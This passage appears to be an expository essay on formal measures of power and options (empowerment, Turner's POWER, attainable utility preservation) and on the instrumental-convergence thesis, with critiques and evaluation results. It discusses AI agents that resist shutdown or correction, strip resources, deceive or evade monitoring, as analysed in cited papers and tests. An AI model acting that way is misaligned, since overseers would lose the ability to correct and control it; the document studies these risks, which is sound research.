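With the first list, a menu of any one item totals 4, any two items 5, and all three 6. With the second, the totals are 3, 5 and 6. Both lists rank longer menus higher, so ranking menus by their number of items is a special case of Kreps's sum, and more than one set of tastes produces that ranking.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose a menu contains item A and a coin flip between B and C. Adding a coin flip between A and B doesn't change the total under the first list but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second, so we can tell which list is the person's by whether she values the addition. Ahn and Sarver (2013) also use what people later pick from the menu, which lets them work out how likely each taste is and detect tastes that people completely overlooked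 when choosing it.

Kreps also assumes that adding an option never makes a set of options worse. Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption for most of their analysis because people sometimes prefer fewer options so that they can avoid temptation. For example, a gambler might leave his wallet at home before walking past a casino.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin and co-authors proposed in 2005, needs no tastes or goals at all. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later observes. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the formula for one step:

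$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

*A* is now the agent's action and *S′* is what its sensors register at the next step. The *mutual information* *I* is the average number of bits someone would learn about the agent's action by seeing only *S′*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is over all the ways to assign probabilities to the agent's actions. For longer horizons, *A* is a sequence of actions.

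If nothing the agent does makes a difference, its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can bring about any one of *N* distinguishable outcomes at will, its empowerment is log₂ *N* bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, so 8 outcomes give 3 bits. In a world without chance, empowerment is therefore the number of reachable outcomes on a logarithmic scale. When chance is involved, empowerment measures only how much the agent's actions influence the outcome. For example, a gambler who must stake everything on a coin toss could end up rich or ruined, but his empowerment is 0 because calling heads or tails doesn't change his odds.

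Because the formula leaves out goals, it can give a high score to influence that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment can choose an interface that gives her broad influence over things irrelevant to all her goals over one that would let her achieve every goal she might have. For instance, a kitchen panel with 1,000 background colours scores about 10 bits, while a panel with four buttons that cook four different meals scores 2. Calculating empowerment also takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually approximate it.

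### Power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals back in. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it by averaging attainable utility over a probability distribution 𝒟 of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

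Rewards here depend only on the state. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives 1. Power is therefore between 0 and 1 if all rewards are.

In the simplest case, each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, it will go to the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With *n* such states, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1).

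The result depends on the distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in 𝒟 is to be in a terminal state, from which the agent can do nothing further, then that state has maximal power. To call one state more powerful than another, we therefore have to name a distribution or show that most distributions agree. Their theorems about the actions most goals favour are meant to show the latter. They also argue that their measure gives more intuitive answers than empowerment in some situations. In its basic form, though, the measure assumes that the agent finds the best plan for every goal, so it overstates how useful money is to someone who would spend it badly.

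### Acting now and learning the goal later

Apart from the subtraction and the scaling, power has the same form as Kreps's sum. We can see this by writing attainable utility as a maximum over plans, where *V<sub>R</sub><sup>π</sup>*(*s*) is the value that plan π achieves for reward function *R*:

$$\sum_{s} \max_{b \in A} U(b, s) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

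On the left, *s* is a taste, and on the right it is the agent's situation. Plans replace menu items, and reward functions replace tastes. In both formulas the maximum is inside the sum or average, so the agent gets into a position first, then learns the goal, and then picks the best item or plan.

The value of flexibility can be measured by comparing spending after learning what you want with spending before. Suppose someone has 2 tokens and will want the loaf, the book, the ticket or the sunset, each with probability 1/4. The sunset is free, and her tokens can buy either the loaf or the book, but not the ticket. If she keeps the tokens until she knows what she wants, she succeeds in three cases out of four. If she has to spend them first, she succeeds in only two, when she wants the item she bought or the sunset. Keeping the tokens therefore raises her chance of success by 1/4. *Dynamic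 Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to saving decisions, in which what a person consumes today limits her choices tomorrow.

Kreps infers a person's goals, or tastes, from how they rank menus, while an analyst has to supply the distribution of goals used to calculate power.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, use the same order of events to explain why an agent should preserve options while its designers are still working out what they want. In their model, a human knows the true reward function and the agent knows only the distribution it comes from. At some random time *t*, the human reveals it. The agent can learn nothing about it earlier, and afterwards it simply follows the best policy. For the period before *t*, they prove that the value of a policy is

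$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\, \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t, \gamma)\right]$$

*R̄* is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the human might have. The first part measures how well the agent does by that average while it waits to learn the goal. The second is its power when it learns the goal, discounted for the delay. The paper's example is an Uber driver without a passenger, who benefits from waiting somewhere with quick access to many likely customers.

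If the human has the same probability *p* of revealing the goal at every step, the problem becomes much easier to solve. The agent can treat it as an ordinary task in which each state earns

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_R(s)\right]$$

with a discount factor of (1 − *p*)γ. A higher *p* puts more weight on keeping options open. Suppose a robot can bolt itself permanently to a workbench, where it would earn 0.6 per step on average over the possible goals. If it stays mobile, it earns 0.5 per step until it learns the goal and 0.9 afterwards. With γ at 0.9, staying mobile is better if the chance of hearing from the designers at each step is above about 4%. Below that, the robot should bolt itself down, because it would probably wait too long for the higher reward.

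The argument assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the human reveals the goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail in practice. An agent that maximises its own power might prevent people from correcting it, or travel too far away for them to reach it easily. They also say that the distribution of possible goals is hard to specify, and the case of worthless tokens shows how much depends on it.

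### Worthless tokens

Suppose the token shop has closed and nobody else accepts tokens, but a holder can still throw them away. Describe each end state by the number of tokens left. Someone with no tokens has one possible end state. Someone with 2 tokens can finish with 0, 1 or 2, and an agent patient enough for the waiting not to matter can settle into whichever of these has the highest reward. The measures then give:

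| Measure | With 0 tokens | With 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable end states | 1 | 3 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Power, with independent uniform rewards | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Average over the four token-shop goals | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The same average with "hold at least 2 tokens" as a fifth goal | 1/5 | 2/5 |

The first three measures rise even though the tokens can't buy anything. With 2,000 tokens, there would be 2,001 end states, empowerment would be about 11 bits, and power would be 0.9995 out of a possible 1, so being able to choose how many worthless tokens to keep would look like near-total control over the future.

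Power takes goals into account, but it fails here because independent uniform rewards make the goal "end up with exactly 1 token" as likely to matter as any other. When a patient agent can settle in any of *n* states, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1), which ranks situations in the same order as counting those states. Foster reports a similar result for a measure Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995, a version of Kreps's sum with explicit probabilities. Arrow's measure ranks menus by counting their options if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely and an option's score is the number of options it beats or ties with.

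This affects the delayed-goal model too. Independent uniform rewards make the average reward the same in every state, and Turner and colleagues prove that the agent should then only maximise its discounted power, so it should keep its worthless tokens. That would be the right decision if its designers might ask for any number of tokens, but the tokens don't help if they only ever want bread, books, boat trips or sunsets.

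Only the sunset is still attainable, so the average over the four shop goals is 1/4 however many tokens the holder has, as most people would expect. But with the miser's goal of holding at least 2 tokens included, having 2 tokens again raises the average, from 1/5 to 2/5. This increase equals the weight on the miser's goal. If such goals have only a thousandth of the total weight, the 2 tokens are worth 0.001.

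Both numbers also depend on how the end states are described. If the description includes the tokens' serial numbers, someone with 2 tokens has four end states, because keeping the first differs from keeping the second. Empowerment is then 2 bits and power is 4/5. If the description includes only what the holder has eaten, read or seen, having tokens makes no difference. Work on empowerment often leaves this choice to the modeller. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that the agent tries to control.

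An option measure can't count differences that its description of outcomes leaves out. If it averages over goals, it also doesn't count differences that affect none of those goals. So we can't use an option measure to determine whether money matters until someone decides which outcomes count as different and which goals to include. Using independent random rewards is also a decision of this kind, because it gives every distinction in the description an equal chance to matter.

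### Time horizon and discounting

The number also depends on how many steps ahead the measure covers. Suppose someone holds 2 worthless tokens and can throw away at most one per step. After one step she can have 2 or 1 left, so her empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps she can have 2, 1 or 0 left, so her empowerment is 1.58 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that counts whole histories instead of end states. Throwing a token away at the first step then counts separately from throwing it away at the second, so there are four histories over two steps and her empowerment is 2 bits.

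A longer horizon can also lower empowerment. If all tokens crumble to dust at midnight, the holder can affect how many she has this evening but not how many she will have tomorrow, so her empowerment over tomorrow's tokens is 0.

The discount factor plays a similar role in power. With one throw per step and independent uniform rewards, the power of someone with 2 tokens is close to 2/3 if γ is near 0, because she cares only about the next step and can reach two states by then. It is about 0.70 if γ is 0.5, and close to 3/4 if γ is near 1. Patience can also lower power. Turner and colleagues work through a case that amounts to an agent moving between two rooms. It starts in a room where it can stay, but it has to leave the second room after one step. An impatient agent has power close to 2/3, since it can pick the better room for the next step. A very patient agent has power of about 0.58,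 because it can spend at most half its time in the second room.

The choice of γ can greatly change the value of usable money. If the shop is open but three steps away, a purchase that scores 1 is worth about 0.73 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.125 when γ is 0.5, so the same tokens are worth almost six times as much to the more patient agent. Similarly, the newly qualified surgeon in the first section has hardly any options over the next week but a great many over the next ten years.

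### Money the holder does not know about

Suppose an aunt secretly deposits $10,000 in an account in her nephew's name. As with the failed logging company, the timing of the change depends on whether the measure uses the facts or the person's beliefs. A measure based on the facts rises at once, but a belief-based measure such as Turner's rises only when the nephew learns of the deposit in a letter from the bank, because until then he has no reason to make a plan that uses the money.

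A measure based on a person's beliefs gives partial value to resources the person thinks they might have. If the nephew thinks there is a 10% chance that an old account in his name holds $10,000, and checking is free, the measure counts him as having a 10% chance of getting the money, whether or not the account exists. His beliefs are the right basis for predicting what he will do, but the actual balance is better for working out how much he could do if somebody told him about the deposit.

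Empowerment raises a related problem when it is measured over observations. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that what an agent can sense limits its control over what it observes. Suppose an agent can add or remove tokens in a sealed box but can never find out how many are inside. It has zero empowerment over its observations, even though it controls the contents of the box. A better sensor would raise the number without giving the agent more control over the tokens.

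An agent that can write any figure it likes on its own bank-balance display has a lot of control over what it observes, but using that control doesn't change the money in the account. *Prediction and Empowerment* therefore distinguishes control over observations that comes from changing the environment itself from other control over observations.

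## Do most goals call for more money and other resources?

An option measure can show how much a resource would expand an agent's options, but not whether the agent would seek it. If agents with very different goals would nearly all collect money and other resources, designers could expect this behaviour without knowing an agent's exact goal.

### The claim

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to amass resources, whatever their goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates his argument with a system whose only goal is more paperclips. The system has reason to preserve itself, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources, because each leads to more paperclips.

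The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, best known from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that some things would help achieve many different goals in many situations, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also held that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so we can't guess a very intelligent machine's goals, but on his view we can still predict that it would seek resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

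### More resources make more plans possible

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn the argument into a mathematical model. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources or produce new ones, and whatever remains carries over to the next step. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total.

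Like the extra money in the first section, extra resources never rule out a plan, so they can't lower the best total the agent can reach.

The main theorems concern a region the agent is *indifferent* to, meaning the agent gives every state of the region the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that returns everything the agent puts in and produces something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels later replace.

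Suppose an agent builds bridges and doesn't care what happens to a wooded valley. Its best possible score outside the valley is 10 without the valley's timber and 14 with it, and logging makes up for the fuel and tools it uses. Every optimal plan then takes something from the valley, because taking nothing would limit the score elsewhere to 10 and the valley itself adds the same amount either way.

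The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the valley. If the best and worst states of the valley differ by 3 points, every optimal plan takes something, since 14 is more than 10 + 3. If they differ by 5, the theorem no longer applies, and an agent that would lose all 5 points by logging scores higher by leaving the trees alone.

A toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how far this can go. Each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1, and the agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn any bit, which permanently destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it cares about a region with three 0s and is indifferent to another region with three bits. Using only the first region, it can burn one bit to fix another, for a score of 1. If it burns all three bits in the other region instead, it scores 3. Benson-Tilsen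 and Soares show that whenever there are enough 0s elsewhere to fix, the agent burns all the bits in a region it is indifferent to, or all but one. In the regions it cares about, it sets nearly every bit to 1 or burns it.

The model also bears on two common objections. Some writers expect powerful machines to trade with people because trade, too, is useful for many goals. In the model, the agent trades only as long as trading brings in more than taking by force, so this objection holds only while people are strong enough to resist. Others point out that space has far more energy than Earth. But an agent can collect both, so it would leave Earth's resources alone only if taking them used up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this unlikely, since each square metre of land gets roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

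These conclusions assume an agent that fully understands how its world works and finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems have to use approximations, and that the model can't establish when such a system would start stripping regions of resources. The model also assumes that the agent can keep unused resources without using any up in storage, which is roughly true of money in a bank but less realistic for grain.

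### Counting goals at a fork

Turner and colleagues, whose measure of power averages attainable utility over many goals, also study which actions most goals favour. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths and can't turn back. The left path leads to a beach, where it will watch the sunset forever. The right path leads to the token shop, where it can buy a loaf, a book or a ticket, and it will then stay with that purchase forever. The agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. If the four end states have independent random rewards from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right path is best with probability 3/4.

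The theorem itself doesn't need independent rewards. Take a reward function that favours the beach, with 10 for the sunset, 3 for the loaf, 2 for the book and 1 for the ticket. There are 24 ways to distribute these four numbers among the four end states. The 10 goes to the sunset in 6 of them and to something in the shop in the other 18. "Most" refers to a count of this kind. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour the right path if, for every reward function *R*,

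$$\#\{\text{rearrangements of } R \text{ favouring right}\} \;\ge\; \#\{\text{rearrangements of } R \text{ favouring left}\}$$

They apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever the sunset has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the loaf's makes the right path best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour right as favour left. The right path is also best in the further cases where the book or the ticket has the highest reward. The argument works because the right branch contains a copy of the left one, meaning that we can relabel the states so that every option on the left becomes an option on the right.

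For a patient agent, only the long-run outcomes have to match. For a less patient agent, the copy has to match step by step. Here it doesn't, because the beach is one step away and the purchases are two steps away. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the right path is best with probability 1/2 + γ/4. This probability is 0.725 when γ is 0.9 and falls to 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next step.

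The theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues leave agents that can't see the whole state, or that choose imperfectly, to future work. The theorems apply most clearly to shutdown. If shutdown is a single end state and staying on leads to several others, staying on is optimal for most reward functions, at least when the agent is very patient. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

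Even within this framework, the action that brings more power isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. Power is an average over goals, so much better outcomes for a few goals can raise it even if another action is slightly better for most.

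### When the count applies to money

The fork also shows that the theorem doesn't by itself make money valuable. Suppose the shop has closed. The right path now leads to a chest of 2 tokens that nobody accepts, and the agent can finish with 0, 1 or 2 of them. There are still three end states on the right and one on the left:

| What is on the right path | Random rewards favouring right | Token-shop goals favouring right |
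|---|---|---|
| An open shop | 3/4 | Loaf, book and ticket |
| A closed shop, counting tokens held | 3/4 | None |
| A closed shop, ignoring tokens held | 1/2 | None |

In the last two rows, the beach is better for the sunset goal, and the choice makes no difference to the other three. Random rewards favour the chest in the second row for the same reason that worthless tokens raised the power score in the previous section. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that wants goods may pick up the worthless tokens if it loses nothing by doing so, but it doesn't need to, because they don't make a better plan possible.

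The cost of getting money matters too. Write *s* for the agent's present situation and *s′* for its situation after it has spent the time and effort needed to get *m*, but without counting *m* itself. Getting the money helps with goal *g* only if *V<sub>g</sub>*(*s′* + *m*) is greater than *V<sub>g</sub>*(*s*). Subtracting *V<sub>g</sub>*(*s′*) from both sides gives

$$\underbrace{V_g(s' + m) - V_g(s')}_{\text{what the money adds}} \;>\; \underbrace{V_g(s) - V_g(s')}_{\text{what getting it costs}}$$

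Suppose a person with 2 tokens can already afford the loaf and the book, and can earn 2 more tokens by working an evening shift. The extra tokens would cover the boat ticket, but the last boat sails before the shift ends, and the worker would also miss the sunset. The shift helps with none of the four goals and prevents one, even though the tokens are valid.

Extra resources can also stop helping. Someone pursuing one of these goals at a time gains nothing from a fifth token, and "buy me a loaf" justifies getting only one. Bostrom's machine always has another digit of π to calculate, so more computing power keeps helping. A goal like this, with no upper limit, can justify gathering resources for as long as they are easy enough to get.

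### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that resources would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he would probably fail anyway. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources, since that would delay the delivery.

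One might reply that getting resources would have few drawbacks for a very intelligent machine. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the machine's desires, which Bostrom says we can't guess. This answer seems too strong for time and effort, since a faster machine needs fewer hours to earn the same money, whatever it wants. But Gallow is right that the machine might object to some of the other things it would have to do.

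He then tests the thesis by imagining an agent with random desires. Each complete way the world could go gets an independent score, with the same average and equal chances of being above or below it by any given amount. In any single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, however lucrative one of them is. With *n* actions, each has at least a 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of being the best, which is 25% for three actions.

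Gallow accepts results like the 3/4 at the fork when further choices follow, even though they look inconsistent with the claim above. Suppose there is a new prize every day, and taking one ends the game. Random desires usually favour waiting on the first day, because the first prize has to be better than all the later ones to be worth taking. He also finds that random desires favour actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, actions that preserve the agent's current desires. But he denies that a preference for later choices amounts to a preference for resources or survival. For example, suppose the safe option ends a game, while anyone who survives a round of Russian roulette faces the same choice again. Random desires will tend to favour playing the first round.

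Gallow disagrees with Benson-Tilsen and Soares largely over what goals can be about. Their agent scores only how each region ends up, so whatever its goal, it takes useful resources whenever they are easy enough to get. Gallow's random desires also cover how the agent gets to an outcome, so his agent may dislike the act of taking resources. He defends this by noting that a machine that loves calculating π might not want to stop calculating to take anything from anyone. That is possible, but designers usually ask for results, such as a delivered parcel or a working program, and such goals are closer to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. Treating every conceivable desire as equally likely therefore probably understates how often money is useful for the goals people give machines.

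Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach an intermediate view. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for many final goals is at least partly true, but may not help much in predicting what agents will do. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem, which is that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, for instance whether raising the probability of success is enough. Attainable utility provides one such account, where something promotes a goal if it raises the best score the agent can expect.

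### What designers choose

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks whether the theorems support a much stronger conclusion, that artificial agents would pursue power until they had permanently disempowered humanity. He is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An incentive to get some money, such as a monthly salary, is very different from an incentive to get it however much that harms others.

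Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model allows for such scruples. If the agent cares enough about a region, it won't strip that region for a modest gain elsewhere. Thorstad objects that the model takes the strength of this concern as given. He finds it unsurprising that an agent harms what it doesn't care about, just as he grinds coffee beans to powder every morning. In the Bit Universe, designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that a large weight isn't enough if the agent values the wrong things there. The agent would fill the region with 1s, whatever pattern the inhabitants preferred. Thorstad correctly replies that the theorems don't show that machines will get human preferences wrong.

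He makes a similar objection to counting reward functions. Suppose an agent can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we rearrange the true moral values of these four acts in every possible way, helping comes out best in only a quarter of cases, the same share as the sunset at the fork. Nobody would conclude from this that a reasonably decent agent will probably harm her. Designers don't pick rearrangements at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

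Thorstad also tests the count with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. An agent that enters can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of every other branch, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could respond that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, and the count no longer supports the argument about shutdown. Or one could accept the result, in which case designers have an easy way to keep agents from causing harm. The chest of worthless tokens has the same problem, since its three end states differ only in the formal model.

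Thorstad also objects to the kind of agent in these models. He thinks it odd to imagine a machine clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand or care why it shouldn't. Turner and Tadepalli have speculated that most reward settings would train advanced systems to seek power, because changing the rewards changes the goals a system learns. Thorstad replies that this claim goes well beyond what anyone has proved.

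The critics' arguments are much weaker against a modest claim about money. Money helps with any goal whose best plan the agent can't yet afford, as long as sellers accept it and it is easy to get. The theorems don't establish how many of the goals designers will choose fit this description, or how much money those goals call for.

### Evidence from current models

If an agent makes money because somebody told it to, that is evidence of its abilities. Its behavior is evidence of convergence only if the agent seeks money, computing power or access that its instructions didn't ask for and its task didn't need. Results from Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business, are evidence of ability, not convergence, because making money is the assignment. The cryptocurrency thefts mentioned in the first section aren't evidence of convergence either, because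 criminals had manipulated the agents into making the transfers.

There is little evidence that AI models seek money unprompted. InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios, tests for behaviour of the general kind that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. A model writes a response to each scenario, and a second model judges whether it shows such behaviour. The six categories are evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, avoiding monitoring, pretending to be aligned and deception. None of them covers acquiring money or other resources, although hacking can bring access and copies need computing power to run on.

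Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these scenarios to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable solutions. If training a model to pursue an objective also teaches it convergent behaviour, the last stage is where we would expect the rate to rise. It did so at first and then fell:

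| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After learning from answer pairs | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Between the first row and the last, 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 changed the other way. The figure for a larger model in the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, although Alparslan and colleagues describe that result as preliminary. They also found that harmful-sounding wording in some scenarios didn't explain the pattern.

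The fall is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more of this behaviour. The exact rates are less reliable, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, some of their responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer, which could account for part of the fall. Written responses to scenarios also show what a model will propose, which may differ from what it would do with real tools and a real bank account.

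Wording can also turn an unprompted test into a prompted one. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses the same 76 scenarios but adds a short instruction to the end of each. One version encourages instrumental behaviour, and the other forbids actions such as deception, resisting shutdown and using credentials. The difference in the rate of instrumental behaviour between the two versions measures how easily an instruction can change the model's behaviour. A high rate with the encouraging version would therefore be evidence of obedience at least as much as of any tendency of the model's own.

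## Should an impact measure count money held, or what the money makes possible?

Many agents will handle money because their tasks require it, so an impact measure has to score every payment and gain. The simplest score is the size of the change in the balance, so earning 2 tokens and spending 2 tokens both count as 2. The alternative is to score how the change affects which goals the agent can achieve. The two scores often disagree, and each misses some events that the other counts.

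### Comparing states of the world

An obvious way to measure an effect is to compare the world after the action with the world as it would otherwise have been. Armstrong and Levinstein made a proposal of this kind in 2017, which Turner and colleagues describe as minimising change to features of the state. The designer lists features, such as the temperature of a room, the number of unbroken vases and the balance of an account. In its simplest form, the measure then adds up how far each feature has moved:

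$$d(s, b) = \sum_{k} w_k\, |f_k(s) - f_k(b)|$$

Here *f<sub>k</sub>*(*s*) is the value of feature *k* in the actual state, *f<sub>k</sub>*(*b*) is its value in the baseline, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight the designer gives it. If the account balance is the only feature and its weight is 1, the score is the change in cash.

No fixed weight on the balance suits every case. A weight large enough for an agent that has no tokens and gains 2 is too large for an agent that already has 4. The designer could add features, such as the prices and whether the shop is open, but would then need a rule for combining them, and a sensible rule would have to reflect what the tokens can buy.

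Turner thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of weights. He had once proposed scoring changes in what kind of thing an object is, such as a vase becoming shards. Later he spent three minutes listing events that such a rule would score wrongly, including losing his keys, being locked in a room and failing a critical test at college. None of these turns one kind of object into another, yet all matter to the person involved. Payments are similar, since a coin is still a coin after it changes hands.

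Turner's main argument is a thought experiment about receiving a $20,000 bonus. In one case, you have no idea what anything is made of, although you can still go about your day. In the other, you have your usual knowledge of the world. Turner predicts that the bonus will feel like an equally big deal in both cases. If our sense of impact came from comparing detailed descriptions of the world, a change in the description should change the feeling. He adds that people who lose confidence that anything has value, for instance after deciding that everything is "only particles", become unsure what is a big deal, even though the world around them hasn't changed.

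At the other extreme, he compares rotating a huge shell of distant stars that nobody can reach with ruining the Earth except for the parts one person needs to survive. The rotation changes far more matter, and it makes every state with the stars in their old places unreachable. But it affects nobody's plans, so ruining the Earth is obviously the bigger impact.

These examples are convincing evidence of what people mean by impact, but weaker evidence of what a designer should measure. To feel that a bonus matters, a person still needs a picture of the world that contains money, prices and things to buy, and Turner accepts that a picture with only one state would be too crude. Attainable utility is also calculated from the state. Turner compares it to a calculator, whose output depends on the machine's physical state even though the sum isn't about that state. Both sides therefore use the state,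 but they disagree about which function of it to penalise.

Critics also point out that the choice of auxiliary goals can bring back the problem of description. If a designer draws goals at random over a very detailed description of the world, most will concern things like the positions of air molecules, much as random goals gave value to worthless tokens. A measure based on attainable goals therefore needs a good list of goals in place of weights on features.

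### Counting cash and capping it

Counting money is crude, but it has practical advantages. A bank can do it without a model of the world, a list of auxiliary goals or any knowledge of how the agent works. An auditor can check the result against a ledger a year later. A payment provider can also refuse any payment above a limit, regardless of what the agent has calculated, whereas an impact penalty works only through the agent's reward.

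Payment schemes for AI agents already use limits of this kind. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user who won't be there to approve a purchase can sign an instruction in advance that sets conditions such as a maximum price. If someone tells an agent to buy a concert ticket for at most $80, and the agent misunderstands and tries to pay $800, the payment should fail without anyone having to ask what else the user might have wanted to do with the money.

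A cap is a constraint, so the agent does as well as it can within the limit and incurs no penalty for spending $79. Turner and colleagues mention much earlier work on agents that maximise reward under constraints, but they don't want to assume that designers can specify all the relevant ones. That is a fair objection to relying on caps alone. Designers can still use a cap for the losses they can foresee, and overspending is one of the easiest to foresee.

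Spending caps fail in predictable ways. Suppose a designer limits a shopping agent to 4 tokens. If every price doubles, the agent can no longer buy the boat ticket, although the rule hasn't changed. Inflation like that of southern Iraq in the 1990s would reduce what the agent could buy every year. A cap also doesn't stop an agent from earning or borrowing, or from doing harm that involves no payment, such as burning down the shop.

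### How AUP scores an action

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a slightly different form of attainable utility, called a *Q-value*. As AXRP explains, *Q*(*s*, *a*) measures how well the agent can achieve a goal if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After that action, the agent pursues the goal as well as it can. Each auxiliary goal has its own Q-values.

Turner and colleagues then assume that the agent can always do nothing for a step, written ∅. For *n* auxiliary goals, the penalty for an action is

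$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

For each goal, the agent compares how well it could do after the action with how well it could do after waiting instead. The penalty is the sum of the sizes of these differences, so gains and losses don't cancel. If the action lets the agent do better by 1 on one goal and worse by 1 on another, the penalty is 2.

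The size of this sum depends on how the designer happened to score the goals. Giving 10 points for success instead of 1 doesn't change how anyone should pursue a goal, but it multiplies the Q-values by 10. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

Finally, they subtract the result from the task reward *R*:

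$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

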